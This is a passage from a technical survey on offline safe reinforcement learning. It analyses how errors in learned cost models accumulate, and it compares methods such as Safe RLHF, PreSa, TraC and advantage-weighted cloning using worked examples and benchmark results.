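The bound is the same for underestimates and overestimates, but they affect the policy differently. An underestimate of 0.02 per step permits a true cost of 40 on a budget of 20. An overestimate of 0.02 uses up the whole budget, so only a policy with no true cost can appear to stay within it. If the overestimate is 0.03, every policy appears to exceed the budget by at least 10, and the multiplier keeps rising until reward hardly matters. The car might then avoid traffic by barely moving. This overcaution is visible in the car's behaviour before anyone is hurt, whereas an underestimate may go unnoticed until a violation occurs.

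Random errors matter less than systematic ones of the same size. If the errors are independent from step to step, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, the total over 1,000 steps is typically off by 0.02 × √1,000, or about 0.6. In their noise tests, Gelo and colleagues moved the stop points in both directions, so the resulting errors were of this milder kind.

Once trained, a cost model assigns the same cost to the same step every time, so any error in that cost repeats whenever the step recurs. If a car holds one position behind a lorry for 1,000 steps, the model adds the same error to the total cost 1,000 times. Errors that average out over the logged drives may therefore not average out over the new policy's drives.

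### Choosing the lowest estimate

Random errors also stop cancelling once the policy selects actions by their estimated cost. Suppose ten actions in some state all have a true cost of 0.1, and the cost model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each estimate is right on average. But the lowest of ten normal draws lies about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected value of the lowest estimate is

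$$0.1-1.54\times 0.05\approx 0.023 .$$

A policy that chose the action with the lowest estimated cost at 1,000 such steps would have a predicted cost of 23 and a true cost of 100. With a hundred actions to choose from, the lowest estimate is below zero on average.

The cost critic propagates this error to earlier steps. Its update for each step uses the predicted cost of the action the policy selects in the next state, so every update can add another underestimate that results from this selection. With γ = 0.99, the critic in this example would converge to a discounted cost of about 2.3, although the true value is 10.

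The problem is less extreme for real policies. Similar actions tend to have similar cost errors, so a hundred neighbouring steering angles might offer only a few independent chances of an underestimate. Training also optimises for reward, which may favour an action with an accurate cost. But raising the multiplier λ gives estimated cost more weight, which can push the policy towards actions with underestimated costs as well as towards safer ones.

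The safeguards in standard offline methods do little about errors in reconstructed costs. CPQ raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions, but an action can be common in the log and still have the wrong reconstructed cost. COptiDICE allows for uncertainty by reweighting the logged steps to raise the estimated cost, but it uses the step costs unchanged. Protection against wrong labels would need a separate margin for the cost model's uncertainty.

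Errors in reconstructed costs are riskiest when high rewards and high costs occur together. Liu and colleagues created "tempting" versions of their datasets by deleting the high-reward trajectories from the lower half of the cost range, so that the best remaining rewards were in high-cost trajectories. If one of these trajectories were given a falsely low cost, it would look better than any other. Based on separate tests with mislabelled trajectories, they stressed that evaluations of these algorithms should consider sensitivity to outliers.

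### When a whole response is one action

If an episode has only one step, costs cannot accumulate. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses such a setting to train a language model to be helpful without being harmful, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The prompt is the state, and the whole response is effectively a single action.

Crowdworkers label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also compare two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harm labels train a cost model C by minimising

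$$-\ln\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_wC(y_w)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_lC(y_l)\big),$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), y_w is the more harmful response and y_l the less harmful one. The sign s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for a harmless one. The comparison term puts the two responses in order, and the other two terms push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below. For example, a harmless response adds 0.13 to the loss through its own sign term if its cost is −2, but 2.13 if its cost is 2. The safe-or-harmful labels thus anchor the level of the costs, which comparisons alone leave open.

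Training then maximises the average reward, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost plus a constant d at or below zero. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to constrain every response but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. Constraining the average lets harmless responses offset harmful ones, though a positive d makes the constraint stricter.

An error of 0.02 in the cost of a response stays at 0.02 because no later steps multiply it. The label and the decision both cover the whole response, so the cost doesn't have to be divided among individual words. The training algorithm processes the response word by word, but it sets the cost to zero until the end, where the cost model evaluates the complete text. The cost model can therefore take account of order and context, as it would have to for the two valves.

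Selection is still a problem because a language model can produce far more than ten responses to a prompt, and training favours those whose cost the cost model underestimates. Dai and colleagues could counter this by collecting new labels. They ran three rounds of training, starting from Alpaca-7B. In each round, they generated responses with the current model, had crowdworkers label them and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the final model more helpful and more harmless than Alpaca-7B.

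Safe RLHF therefore has two advantages over offline control, the single action and the new labels, but its success doesn't show how much either contributed. Later methods have changed other parts of the design. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires the cost constraint to hold with high confidence, and SafeDPO, which replaces the reinforcement learning stage with supervised learning.

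### A comparison with direct training

Gong and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's two-stage approach works less well in long control tasks, where errors in the learned rewards and costs accumulate. They compared it with PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment), which trains the policy on labelled clips without a reward or cost model.

The tests used 10,000 pairs of clips for each of the 38 DSRL tasks, with labels generated from the simulator's true values. The clip with the higher total reward was labeled as preferred, and a clip was labeled as safe if its total cost stayed within its share of the budget. For example, with a budget of 20 for 1,000 steps, a safe clip of 100 steps could have a total cost of at most 2. The two-stage baseline, Safe-RLHF (CDT), fitted reward and cost models to these labels and then trained CDT on the models' outputs.

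Two of the other baselines used the true signals: CDT with true rewards and costs, and behaviour cloning of only the safe trajectories. Gong and colleagues evaluated every method with three budgets and three random seeds. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average normalised reward, then the average cost as a multiple of the budget, so a cost above 1 is over budget.

| Method | SafetyGymnasium (21 tasks) | BulletSafetyGym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Tasks within the limit |
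|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.51 | 31 of 38 |
| Safe-RLHF (CDT) | 0.32 / 1.70 | 0.59 / 1.49 | 0.37 / 1.25 | 12 of 38 |
| CDT, true rewards and costs | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 of 38 |
| Cloning of safe trajectories, true costs | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 of 38 |

PreSa was much safer than the two-stage baseline but earned less reward in all three groups. Its average cost was 0.78 on the ten SafetyGymnasium tasks selected for the paper's main text, but 1.23 over all 21 tasks, largely because two running robots had costs of 5.89 and 4.11. Cloning the safe trajectories, which uses true costs, kept as many tasks within the limit as PreSa did, so PreSa's advantage over methods with true costs depends on which method it is compared with.

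PreSa and Safe-RLHF (CDT) differ in their networks and training objectives, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of cost errors. Even with perfect signals, CDT exceeded the limit on 17 tasks, so CDT itself accounts for part of the gap.

Comparing CDT's results under true signals with its results under learned ones comes closer to isolating the effect of cost errors, because the algorithm stays the same. With learned signals, CDT's cost was higher on 27 of the 38 tasks, and it stayed within the cost limit on nine fewer tasks. But the rewards were also learned. On the Walker2d task, switching to learned signals cut the reward from 0.78 to 0.11 and raised the cost from 0.06 to 1.42. A bad reward model could have contributed to both changes by, for example, rewarding the wrong movements. A cleaner test would combine true rewards with learned costs.

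The test also provides little evidence about the critic and the multiplier, since CDT uses neither. If the learned cost model also supplies the costs that CDT subtracts from its target while it acts, the model's errors enter a second time. The OSIL experiments isolate cost errors better, because Burnwal and colleagues trained the same algorithm with true costs and with learned costs, without using rewards. The true costs gave better results on three of the six tasks.

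Gong and colleagues also flipped some of the safety labels on four tasks while leaving the reward preferences unchanged. The next table shows the average costs over these tasks.

| Safety labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF (CDT) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| PreSa | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

PreSa's average cost tripled as more labels were flipped, but it stayed below the two-stage baseline's at every noise level. The baseline did no worse with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, and on one drone task its cost fell from 3.12 to 0.76. If wrong safety labels were the main source of the baseline's violations, its cost should have risen clearly. This suggests that many of the violations have another cause, though the evidence is weak because there were only four tasks and the results varied widely between noise levels.

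Direct training avoids an explicit cost model, but in PreSa's case the policy's safety is sensitive to the training settings. Gong and colleagues varied four of these settings on the BulletSafetyGym tasks: two that tie the policy to the logged behaviour, one for the relative weight of safe and unsafe clips, and one for how reliably the policy has to separate them. In each sweep, only the value used in the main experiments gave an average cost below the limit. These results hardly support Gong and colleagues' description of PreSa as generally performing well across settings. Someone with only a fixed log would have no simulator in which to find the right values.

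The average cost on the same eight tasks also fell with more data, from 2.01 with 100 pairs of clips to 1.09 with 500 and 0.84 with 2,000. Using more than 2,000 pairs brought little further improvement. Clip length had a smaller effect, with average costs of 1.06 for 32 steps, 0.81 for 64 and 0.90 for 128.

A smaller experiment used human labels for simulated driving. People compared clips, labelled them safe or unsafe, and later judged the trained policies' drives without knowing which method produced each one. They judged 87% of PreSa's drives through an intersection and 83% of its U-turns safe, compared with 70% and 55% for Safe-RLHF (CDT). The two methods ranked the same way with human labels as with simulated labels, though again the comparison is between two different algorithms.

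### When wrong labels do little harm

Errors in the labels don't always reach the policy. Li and colleagues trained ordinary offline algorithms on three kinds of wrong reward: zero everywhere, random numbers, and the true reward with its sign reversed. The policies still performed well on many datasets.

In one example, the logged data come from a simulated hopping robot whose episodes end when it falls or after 1,000 steps. The logged behaviour kept the robot upright for 457 steps on average, and behaviour cloning for 541. ATAC, a pessimistic actor-critic algorithm, kept it upright for 808 steps when trained with the true reward and for at least 997 with each of the three wrong rewards. Its normalised score was 85 with the true reward and between 91 and 94 with the wrong rewards.

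Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct", the tendency of pessimistic algorithms to favour policies that can stay within the logged data for a long time. The effect is like that of a CMDP with a cost of 1 for every step outside the data. In the hopping log, recordings of falls are short, so a policy has to stay upright to remain within the data for long, and the reward hardly matters.

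The theorem by Li and colleagues has three main conditions. The data must cover the steps of an optimal policy, the algorithm must be sufficiently pessimistic, and the data must have a "positive bias", meaning that policies that stay within the data also do well by the true reward. For safety, the data must contain only safe states, and some safe policy must be able to stay within the data. With high probability, the learned policy then visits only safe states, whatever the reward labels.

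A log with stop feedback can have a positive bias of this kind, because a monitor cuts the unsafe episodes short. But if the data mark the halt as a normal end state, the policy may learn to trigger it, because stopping there counts as staying within the data. For this reason, Li and colleagues removed the final transitions of falling robots when they used wrong rewards.

The safety claim was tested on 16 SafetyGymnasium datasets by deleting every transition with a nonzero cost and training ATAC and a similar algorithm, PSPI, on the rest, with no cost critic or multiplier. With a cost limit of 1, ATAC was safe on 9 tasks and PSPI on 6, compared with 7 when the best published offline safe method was chosen separately for each task. Both algorithms failed on all four tasks where a robot circles, and ATAC's costs there were between 2.79 and 5.96, above the 0.69 to 2.53 of the published methods.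 On the other tasks, seven of the two algorithms' nine failures were narrow, with costs of at most 1.29.

The deletions relied on the simulator's true step costs. The experiment therefore shows that an algorithm can work without a cost critic and a cost multiplier, but not that it can work without step labels. With reconstructed costs, someone would have to choose a threshold for deleting steps. Errors too small to move a step across the threshold would do no harm and would not add up over 1,000 steps. But a dangerous step whose reconstructed cost fell below the threshold would stay in the data, and the algorithm would treat it as safe. Deleting too many steps could also remove the only safe way out of a difficult situation.

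The reward experiments had exceptions. On logs from a two-legged running robot, the algorithms mostly did no better with wrong rewards than behaviour cloning. All of this robot's episodes last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate their quality. The algorithms also needed better rewards on logs from a wide mix of policies, because these logs offer many ways to stay within the data. CQL, another widely used offline algorithm, scored 81 with the true reward on one walking-robot log and at most 15 with the wrong ones. Li and colleagues also chose each agent's settings by its true score, so the true reward still influenced the results indirectly.

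DSRL is a poor match for the conditions unless it is filtered first. Its logs come from a deliberate mix of cautious and reckless policies, so a policy can stay within the data and still be unsafe. The experiments with wrong rewards are therefore no reason to expect that a constrained algorithm trained on the full logs would tolerate wrong costs.

The PROCO tests by Xue and colleagues also suggest that safe data are not enough for every algorithm. Without PROCO's simulated violations, FISOR had an average cost of about 107. The stricter cost limit in the later tests does not explain this failure, because 107 is also far above the limit of roughly 34 that Li and colleagues used. A likelier reason is that FISOR penalises departures from the data too weakly to keep the policy away from unsafe states.

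## Whether exact per-step costs are enough

Most policies trained with exact per-step costs exceeded the budget in a September 2026 test by Haroon and Fleming. They took the true costs from the simulators and gave them to a common offline method that copies logged actions with different weights. They conclude that weighting single steps fails even with exact information about safety, and they use this result to justify selecting whole trajectories.

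Their paper is a preprint, and no independent replication seems to have appeared yet. Gong and colleagues argued in 2025 that cost constraints at each time step lead to overcautious or unsafe policies, but that argument is about constraints rather than weights, so it doesn't confirm the new result.

### Copying better actions more often

Ordinary behaviour cloning gives every logged action the same weight. In advantage-weighted cloning, which Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, developed for rewards, the weight grows with the action's estimated merit. The policy maximises

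$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[e^{A(s,a)/\beta}\,\ln\pi(a\mid s)\Big] .$$

The advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a does than the average logged action in state s. A lower temperature β makes the weights favour good actions more strongly. In a safety version, an action does better if it leads to a lower cost.

Suppose that in some state, half the drivers brake, with a future cost of 0, and half hold speed, with a future cost of 2. The average cost is 1, so braking has an advantage of 1 and holding speed has an advantage of −1. With β = 1, the weights are 2.72 and 0.37, and the trained policy brakes 88% of the time. With β = 0.5, it brakes 98% of the time.

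In general, if μ is the logged behaviour, the best policy for this objective is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \mu(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta} .$$

Peng and colleagues derive this formula by finding the policy that improves most on the logged behaviour while staying within a limited distance of it. The policy therefore keeps some probability on every action in the log, however bad, and gives a common action more probability than an equally good rare one. If only one driver in ten had braked in the example, the policy with β = 1 would brake just 45% of the time. Peng and colleagues also cap the weights, because very large ones can make training unstable.

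### Exact costs on nine tasks

Haroon and Fleming normally judge an action by a value learned from comparisons between clips. In their oracle tests, which use perfect information, they replaced this value with the true cost of each step or with the true discounted future cost. The next table shows the average cost per episode on five tasks with running or swimming robots and four navigation tasks.

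| Task | Budget | Plain cloning | Exact step costs | Exact future costs | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 106 | 235 | 297 | 0 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 10 | 24 | 50 | 7 |
| Ant | 20 | 175 | 169 | 251 | 0 |
| Hopper | 20 | 131 | 85 | 64 | 18 |
| Swimmer | 20 | 92 | 19 | 56 | 1 |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 19.4 | 14.0 |
| CarGoal2 | 25 | 38.5 | 37.7 | 35.7 | 29.4 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 36.9 | 35.0 | 32.8 | 22.1 |
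| PointGoal2 | 25 | 76.6 | 83.7 | 73.6 | 50.0 |
| Tasks within budget | | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Using exact per-step costs kept Swimmer and CarGoal1 within budget, but plain cloning kept at least as many tasks within budget. The HalfCheetah result is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 43 to 427 over three training runs, but even the lower end is twice the budget.

However, the last column shows that the same weighting method met the budget on seven tasks when it used a value learned from comparisons. On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Swimmer, this was mostly because the policy no longer did the task well, and its reward fell to between 8% and 21% of plain cloning's. But it kept the full reward on Walker2d and about 80% on Ant. Weighting single steps can therefore produce a safe policy, and the remaining question is why exact costs did worse than estimated ones.

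An exact step cost stays at 0 until a violation occurs, so it gives no warning. On all nine tasks, by contrast, the learned value declined as a violation approached. Haroon and Fleming therefore regard the learned value's ability to generalise beyond its labels as the essential signal.

Exact future costs take later steps into account, but a value that depends only on the state can rate an action only by how the value changes from one state to the next. In the five-step driving log, the remaining cost is 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0. It doesn't change when the driver accelerates, and it falls after each of the two tailgating steps because that step's cost is then in the past. A method that compared only successive values would therefore give the tailgating steps the highest weights. Also counting each step's own cost would make all five advantages 0. Neither version singles out the acceleration, because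 one recorded drive doesn't show what would have happened after a different action. This may be part of why exact future costs led to more violations than plain cloning on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant.

Haroon and Fleming also tested the effect of the temperature β separately, using the learned value. When they lowered β from 3 to 0.3 and then to 0.1, the number of tasks within budget rose from one to four and then to five. They had predicted in writing that no setting would meet the budget on CarGoal2, PointGoal1 or PointGoal2. The prediction held for CarGoal2 and PointGoal2 but failed on PointGoal1, where the average cost fell from 30.5 to 22.1 and then to 16.4, while the reward fell from 17.5 to 10.8. They narrowed their claim as a result.

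Two further tests support their suspicion that the weighting is at fault. When they judged each action by what happened over the next five steps instead of the next one, costs rose on eight of the nine tasks. They also applied the weighting to a policy that had learned only from truly safe trajectories. That policy had met the budget on seven tasks, but with the weighting it exceeded the budget on five of them.

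### The corridor

Haroon and Fleming also use a small invented example to prove that weighting can fail. A robot crosses a corridor in T steps, and its state is the step number. At every step it can act safely, at a cost of 0, or take a risk, at a cost of 1, and it moves to the next step either way. The budget is 0. In the log, 20% of the trajectories come from an expert who always acts safely. In the others, each action is safe with probability 0.7, independently of the other actions.

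The share of safe actions at each step is

$$\bar p=0.2+0.8\times 0.7=0.76 .$$

A cloned policy learns this share and draws each action separately, so it gets through ten steps safely with probability 0.76¹⁰, or 0.064. About 22% of the logged trajectories are safe over ten steps. The policy does worse than the data because the state doesn't show who is driving, so it can't keep following the expert from one step to the next.

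Now give safe actions W times the weight of risky ones. By the formula for the best policy, the probability of a safe action becomes

$$p'=\frac{\bar p\,W}{\bar p\,W+1-\bar p} .$$

With W = 20 this is 0.984. The table shows the probability of crossing the whole corridor without a risky action.

| Weight ratio W | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain cloning) | 0.064 | about 0 | about 0 |
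| 20 | 0.855 | 0.21 | about 0 |
| 400 | 0.992 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 6,156 | 0.9995 | 0.995 | 0.95 |

To cross T steps safely with probability 1 − ε, the ratio has to be at least

$$W\ \ge\ \frac{1-\bar p}{\bar p}\cdot\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^{-1/T}-1} ,$$

which grows in proportion to T when T is large. For a probability of 95%, W has to be about 61 at ten steps and 6,156 at 1,000. Any fixed ratio fails if the corridor is long enough.

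Cloning only the trajectories with a total cost of 0 works for trajectories of any length, because they contain no risky actions to copy. The log needs just one such trajectory. With 50 trajectories, the chance that none comes from the expert is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000.

### How far the corridor explains the failures

The proof is correct, but the corridor has a budget of 0 and counts an episode as a failure after one risky action, whereas the nine tasks have budgets of 20 or 25 on the average cost. With W = 20, a policy takes about 15.5 risky actions in 1,000 steps. It almost never crosses the corridor without taking one, but its average cost would be within a budget of 20. The example therefore can't explain an average cost of 235 on HalfCheetah.

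The corridor's failures also come from drawing actions at random. Even after plain cloning, a policy that always took its most likely action would act safely at every step, because the safe action has probability 0.76. Haroon and Fleming tested their robot policies without randomness, using the mean action in each state. If the safe action were the number 0 and the risky one 1, the mean after plain cloning would be 0.24. Whether that is dangerous depends on the task. Driving slightly faster than the safest driver may be harmless, but if half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that takes the average action will hit it.

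Finally, a ratio in the thousands is less extreme than it sounds. With exact step costs, the advantages of the two actions differ by 1, so the ratio is

$$W=e^{1/\beta} .$$

Haroon and Fleming list a temperature β of 0.1 for this method, which gives a ratio of 22,026. At that ratio, the policy crosses 1,000 steps safely with probability 0.986, and the probability drops below 0.95 only after about 3,600 steps. Doubling the length of the corridor doubles the ratio required, but 1/β only has to increase by 0.69.

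They also list a cap of 20 on the weights, and treat it as a cap on the ratio. Peng and colleagues' version limits only the largest weights. The smallest can still be close to 0, so the ratio is not limited unless the weights also have a minimum. In the corridor, with β = 0.1, the weights are about 11 for the safe action and 0.0005 for the risky one, so a cap of 20 would not change either weight.

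### Other ways to use exact costs

A learner that picks the lowest-cost action at each step solves the corridor immediately, whatever the corridor's length, and needs no expert or weight ratio. The proposition therefore concerns one way of turning costs into a policy, and methods differ widely in how they do this.

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) describes two common alternatives to weighted cloning. One trains the policy to maximise the critic's value directly, with a penalty for straying from the logged behaviour. The other, used in BCQ, samples several actions from a cloned policy and takes the best one.

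Suppose the robot in the corridor draws N actions from plain cloning at each step and takes the one with the lowest cost. It then acts riskily only when all N are risky, which has probability 0.24ᴺ. With seven draws per step, it crosses 1,000 steps safely with probability 0.955. To match this, weighted cloning would need to weight safe actions more than 6,000 times as heavily as risky ones.

A direct penalty on predicted cost does less well if the policy must also imitate the whole log, as in OSIL, the method by Burnwal and colleagues. In the corridor, the cloning term always rewards keeping some probability on the risky action, since 24% of the logged actions are risky. If r is the probability of a risky action, the two terms balance when

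$$\lambda=\frac{0.24}{r}-\frac{0.76}{1-r} ,$$

where λ is the weight of the penalty. A 95% chance of crossing 1,000 steps requires λ to be about 4,700. The requirement grows with the length of the corridor much as the weight ratio does, so the difficulty lies in imitating unsafe actions at all, whether or not the method uses weights.

The budget-tracking method by Brahmanage and Kumar, which met the cost limit on all 38 DSRL tasks, shows that weighted cloning and exact costs can work together. Its weights depend only on reward. For each logged action, training draws a random budget between the lowest future cost that the action allows and a fixed maximum. Every logged step stays in the training data, but no action is paired with a budget too small for it. In the corridor, a risky action needs a budget of at least 1. A policy with a budget of 0 would therefore train only on safe examples,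 so the weights would not have to suppress risky actions.

Li and colleagues deleted the steps that incurred a cost from the log before training a pessimistic algorithm. Doing the same for the corridor task also solves it, and even plain behavior cloning succeeds because no risky actions remain in the log.

The corridor also favours whole-trajectory selection because it contains an expert. Without one, a trajectory of 100 steps would be safe with probability 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10¹⁶. Selection would then have no safe trajectories to choose from, but choosing the lowest-cost action at each step would still work, since it can combine safe steps from different trajectories. This stitching makes exact step costs attractive. Haroon and Fleming point out that safe trajectories make up 9% to 52% of the logs in their benchmark tasks, so selection does have safe trajectories to choose from there.

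Exact step costs do not guarantee a safe policy on harder tasks. In Haroon and Fleming's comparison on fifteen tasks, CDT, CPQ and COptiDICE had exact step costs but stayed within budget on at most five. These methods have to predict future costs and cope with gaps in the log, problems that do not arise in the corridor. With reconstructed costs, choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost would also favour actions whose costs are underestimated. Weighted cloning stays closer to the log, so it is less exposed to such errors but keeps more of the log's unsafe behaviour.

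### A value that ignores the action

The learned value that Haroon and Fleming use for weighting depends only on the state. In the corridor, safe and risky actions lead to the same next state, so they receive equal weight. The weight ratio W is then 1, and the policy is no better than plain cloning.

Their method of scoring trajectories, which averages the same kind of value over an episode, would also fail in the corridor, because every trajectory passes through the same states and would get the same score. The selection that succeeds in the proof uses each trajectory's true total cost, which their method doesn't have. On real tasks, states usually contain some information about earlier actions. For example, a robot that has just accelerated is moving faster, so the value can at least reflect the action's effect.

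Haroon and Fleming tried two action-aware versions. In the first, they trained the value on states and actions together, using the same comparisons, and used it to select trajectories. As before, four of five tasks stayed within budget with similar rewards. On Hopper the average cost rose from 18 to 29, although the three training runs ranged from 14 to 37. This test shows that selecting trajectories gains little from knowing the actions, but it did not weight single steps, so it doesn't show how weighting would behave.

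The second version is directly relevant to the oracle results. Haroon and Fleming trained a network on exact future costs and used a learned model of the robot's motion to estimate where different actions would lead. They then weighted the actions within each state by these estimates.

| Task | Budget | Exact step costs | Exact future costs, action-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 235 | 0 |
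| Walker2d | 20 | 24 | 0 |
| Ant | 20 | 169 | 5 |
| Hopper | 20 | 85 | 14 |
| Swimmer | 20 | 19 | 32 |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 22.9 | 19.0 |
| CarGoal2 | 25 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 35.0 | 31.5 |
| PointGoal2 | 25 | 83.7 | 49.6 |

The policies now stayed within budget on five of the nine tasks, compared with two for exact step costs and one for exact future costs without the action model. On Walker2d, Ant and CarGoal1, they earned about as much reward as plain cloning, or more, so they did not stay within budget merely by doing nothing. The HalfCheetah policy kept 73% of plain cloning's reward, and the Hopper policy kept 37%.

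Haroon and Fleming emphasise the three navigation tasks that still failed, and describe that result as the strongest form of the obstacle. The results for the running robots suggest a different reading. The largest violations in the oracle tests, on HalfCheetah and Ant, disappeared once the method could compare actions, even though it still weighted single steps. The new value also came from a network that could generalise across similar states, and the test can't separate the two effects. But it does show that the violations of 235 and 169 were not an unavoidable result of weighting.

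The remaining failures on navigation tasks are also weaker evidence that exact costs are not enough than they seem. The action-aware version relies on predictions of the next state, which were also PROCO's weak point there. The training costs were exact, but the estimated cost of an action the robot had not taken was only as accurate as the motion model.

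## Learning from trajectory labels without step costs

Someone who has only safety labels for whole episodes can train a policy without step costs. The simplest method deletes every episode whose total cost exceeds the cost limit and trains a policy to imitate the rest. DSRL includes this method as a baseline called BC-Safe. In the DSRL tests described earlier, BC-Safe stayed within the cost limit on more tasks than CDT did with exact step costs.

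BC-Safe needs a safety label for every episode and learns nothing from the unsafe ones. It ignores reward, so it gives slow drives the same weight as fast ones. It also trains on episodes with costs right up to the budget, so a policy that drives slightly worse than its examples can exceed the budget. Haroon and Fleming found average costs of 37 on Swimmer, where the budget was 20, and of 33 and 44 on two navigation tasks with a budget of 25, although no training episode was over budget.

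### Learning from unsafe trajectories too

TraC (trajectory classification; Gong et al., 2025) keeps the unsafe episodes as examples of what to avoid. It first labels trajectories as desirable or undesirable. Every trajectory over the budget is undesirable. TraC ranks the rest by total reward and labels the top half desirable, or the top quarter in MetaDrive. It labels the remaining safe trajectories undesirable in SafetyGymnasium and leaves them out in the other two simulators. The five-step driving log is undesirable with a budget of 1. With a budget of 2 it is safe, and it is desirable if its reward of 9.4 ranks high enough among the safe drives.

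In the experiments, this split came from DSRL's cost column. TraC only uses whether each trajectory's total cost exceeds the budget, so an annotator's judgment could replace the column, but Gong and colleagues did not test this. Each DSRL task has three budgets, so annotators would have to judge every episode against each of them.

Before the main training, TraC clones the whole log to obtain a reference policy π_ref. It then gives each trajectory a score that compares the new policy π with this reference:

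$$\psi(\tau,\pi)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\alpha\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

The score is positive if the new policy makes the logged actions more likely than the reference does, and α sets its scale. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the score into a probability that the trajectory is desirable. Training minimises

$$-\,w_\tau\ln\sigma(\psi)\ \text{ for desirable},\qquad -\,w_\tau\ln\big(1-\sigma(\psi)\big)\ \text{ for undesirable trajectories.}$$

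The weight w_τ is 1 for unsafe trajectories, rises with reward for desirable ones, and falls with reward for safe but undesirable ones. Further weights make the undesirable group count two to four times as much as the desirable group.

Suppose the reference policy accelerates with probability 0.5 at step 1 of the driving log, and the log is undesirable. Before training, the new policy is the same as the reference policy, so the score is 0, the probability that the drive is desirable is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the new policy's probability of accelerating to 0.2 and changes nothing else, then with α = 1 the score is ln 0.4 = −0.92. The probability that the drive is desirable falls to 0.29 and the loss falls to 0.34.

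A more direct approach would raise the log-probability of good trajectories and lower that of bad ones. But a log-probability has no lower bound, so training could keep reducing the loss by making one bad action less and less likely. TraC's loss, by contrast, levels off once a bad trajectory has a very low score.

TraC stayed within the cost limit on 34 of the 38 DSRL tasks, failing on Swimmer, HalfCheetah and two tasks in which a car circles. It earned more reward than BC-Safe in all three simulators, most clearly in MetaDrive, where the average normalised reward rose from 0.18 to 0.53 at about the same cost. The unsafe trajectories may not account for all of this gain, because TraC also discards safe trajectories with low rewards. When Gong and colleagues trained on only the desirable trajectories in three tasks, they still got high rewards and fairly low costs, though using both desirable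 and undesirable trajectories worked best. Training on only the undesirable ones gave very low rewards and, on one task, a very high cost, because the policy had no good behaviour to imitate.

TraC is best understood as a correction to behaviour cloning, because it depends heavily on the cloning pretraining. Without pretraining, the average reward on the BulletSafetyGym tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.12, and the average cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71 times the budget. A policy that started from cloning but used a uniform reference in the score kept its reward, and its cost hardly changed on seven of the eight tasks.

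### Step credit inside a trajectory score

TraC has no cost model, but its policy still assigns credit to steps. In weighted cloning, the trained policy is proportional to the logged behaviour times e^(A/β), where A is the advantage. Rearranging this formula gives

$$A(s,a)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\text{a term that depends only on } s .$$

Each log-ratio in TraC's score therefore acts as an advantage for one step. In the example above, accelerating at step 1 receives −0.92 and the other four steps receive 0. The score would be the same if the new policy had instead reduced the probability of holding speed at step 5 by the same factor. We can't tell from this drive's label which change is right, just as we can't determine the step costs from it.

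All scores are 0 at the start of training, so without discounting, training pushes equally hard against the logged action at every step of an undesirable trajectory. This is similar to RLSF's rule of copying a verdict onto every step. If an action is equally common in desirable trajectories, it also receives pushes in the opposite direction, and these cancel the first ones if the two groups have equal weight. Training would again assign part of the blame to the warehouse robot's horn, which sounds at every contact.

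Later in training, the pushes differ from RLSF's labels because they depend on the whole trajectory's score. With α = 1, the push is σ(ψ), which is 0.5 at a score of 0 but only 0.05 at a score of −3. Once the policy avoids one clearly bad action, the push against the trajectory's other actions is also small. Gong and colleagues say that ordinary cloning loses sequential information because it handles each action separately. TraC's score is also a sum over separate actions, so TraC adds only this factor shared by all of a trajectory's steps. Two trajectories with the same states and actions in a different order get the same score, unless the states or the discounting reflect the order.

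TraC often trains on segments of trajectories, using three quarters of an episode in SafetyGymnasium and one quarter in MetaDrive. Each segment keeps the label of the whole trajectory, so a harmless quarter of an unsafe MetaDrive episode is labeled undesirable. This makes credit assignment less precise.

In TraC, assigning credit to the wrong steps does less damage than errors in a per-step cost column would. It can make the policy choose a bad action, but TraC has no critic that sums the errors over 1,000 steps and compares the total with a budget. However, TraC also doesn't estimate the policy's cost. If the budget changes from 20 to 30, someone has to sort the logged trajectories again and retrain the policy.

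### Safety verdicts and reward preferences in PreSa

PreSa, the method that Gong and colleagues published in 2026, uses the same kind of score for clips, together with the safety verdicts and reward comparisons described earlier. Its objective starts from a clip's score relative to a reference point:

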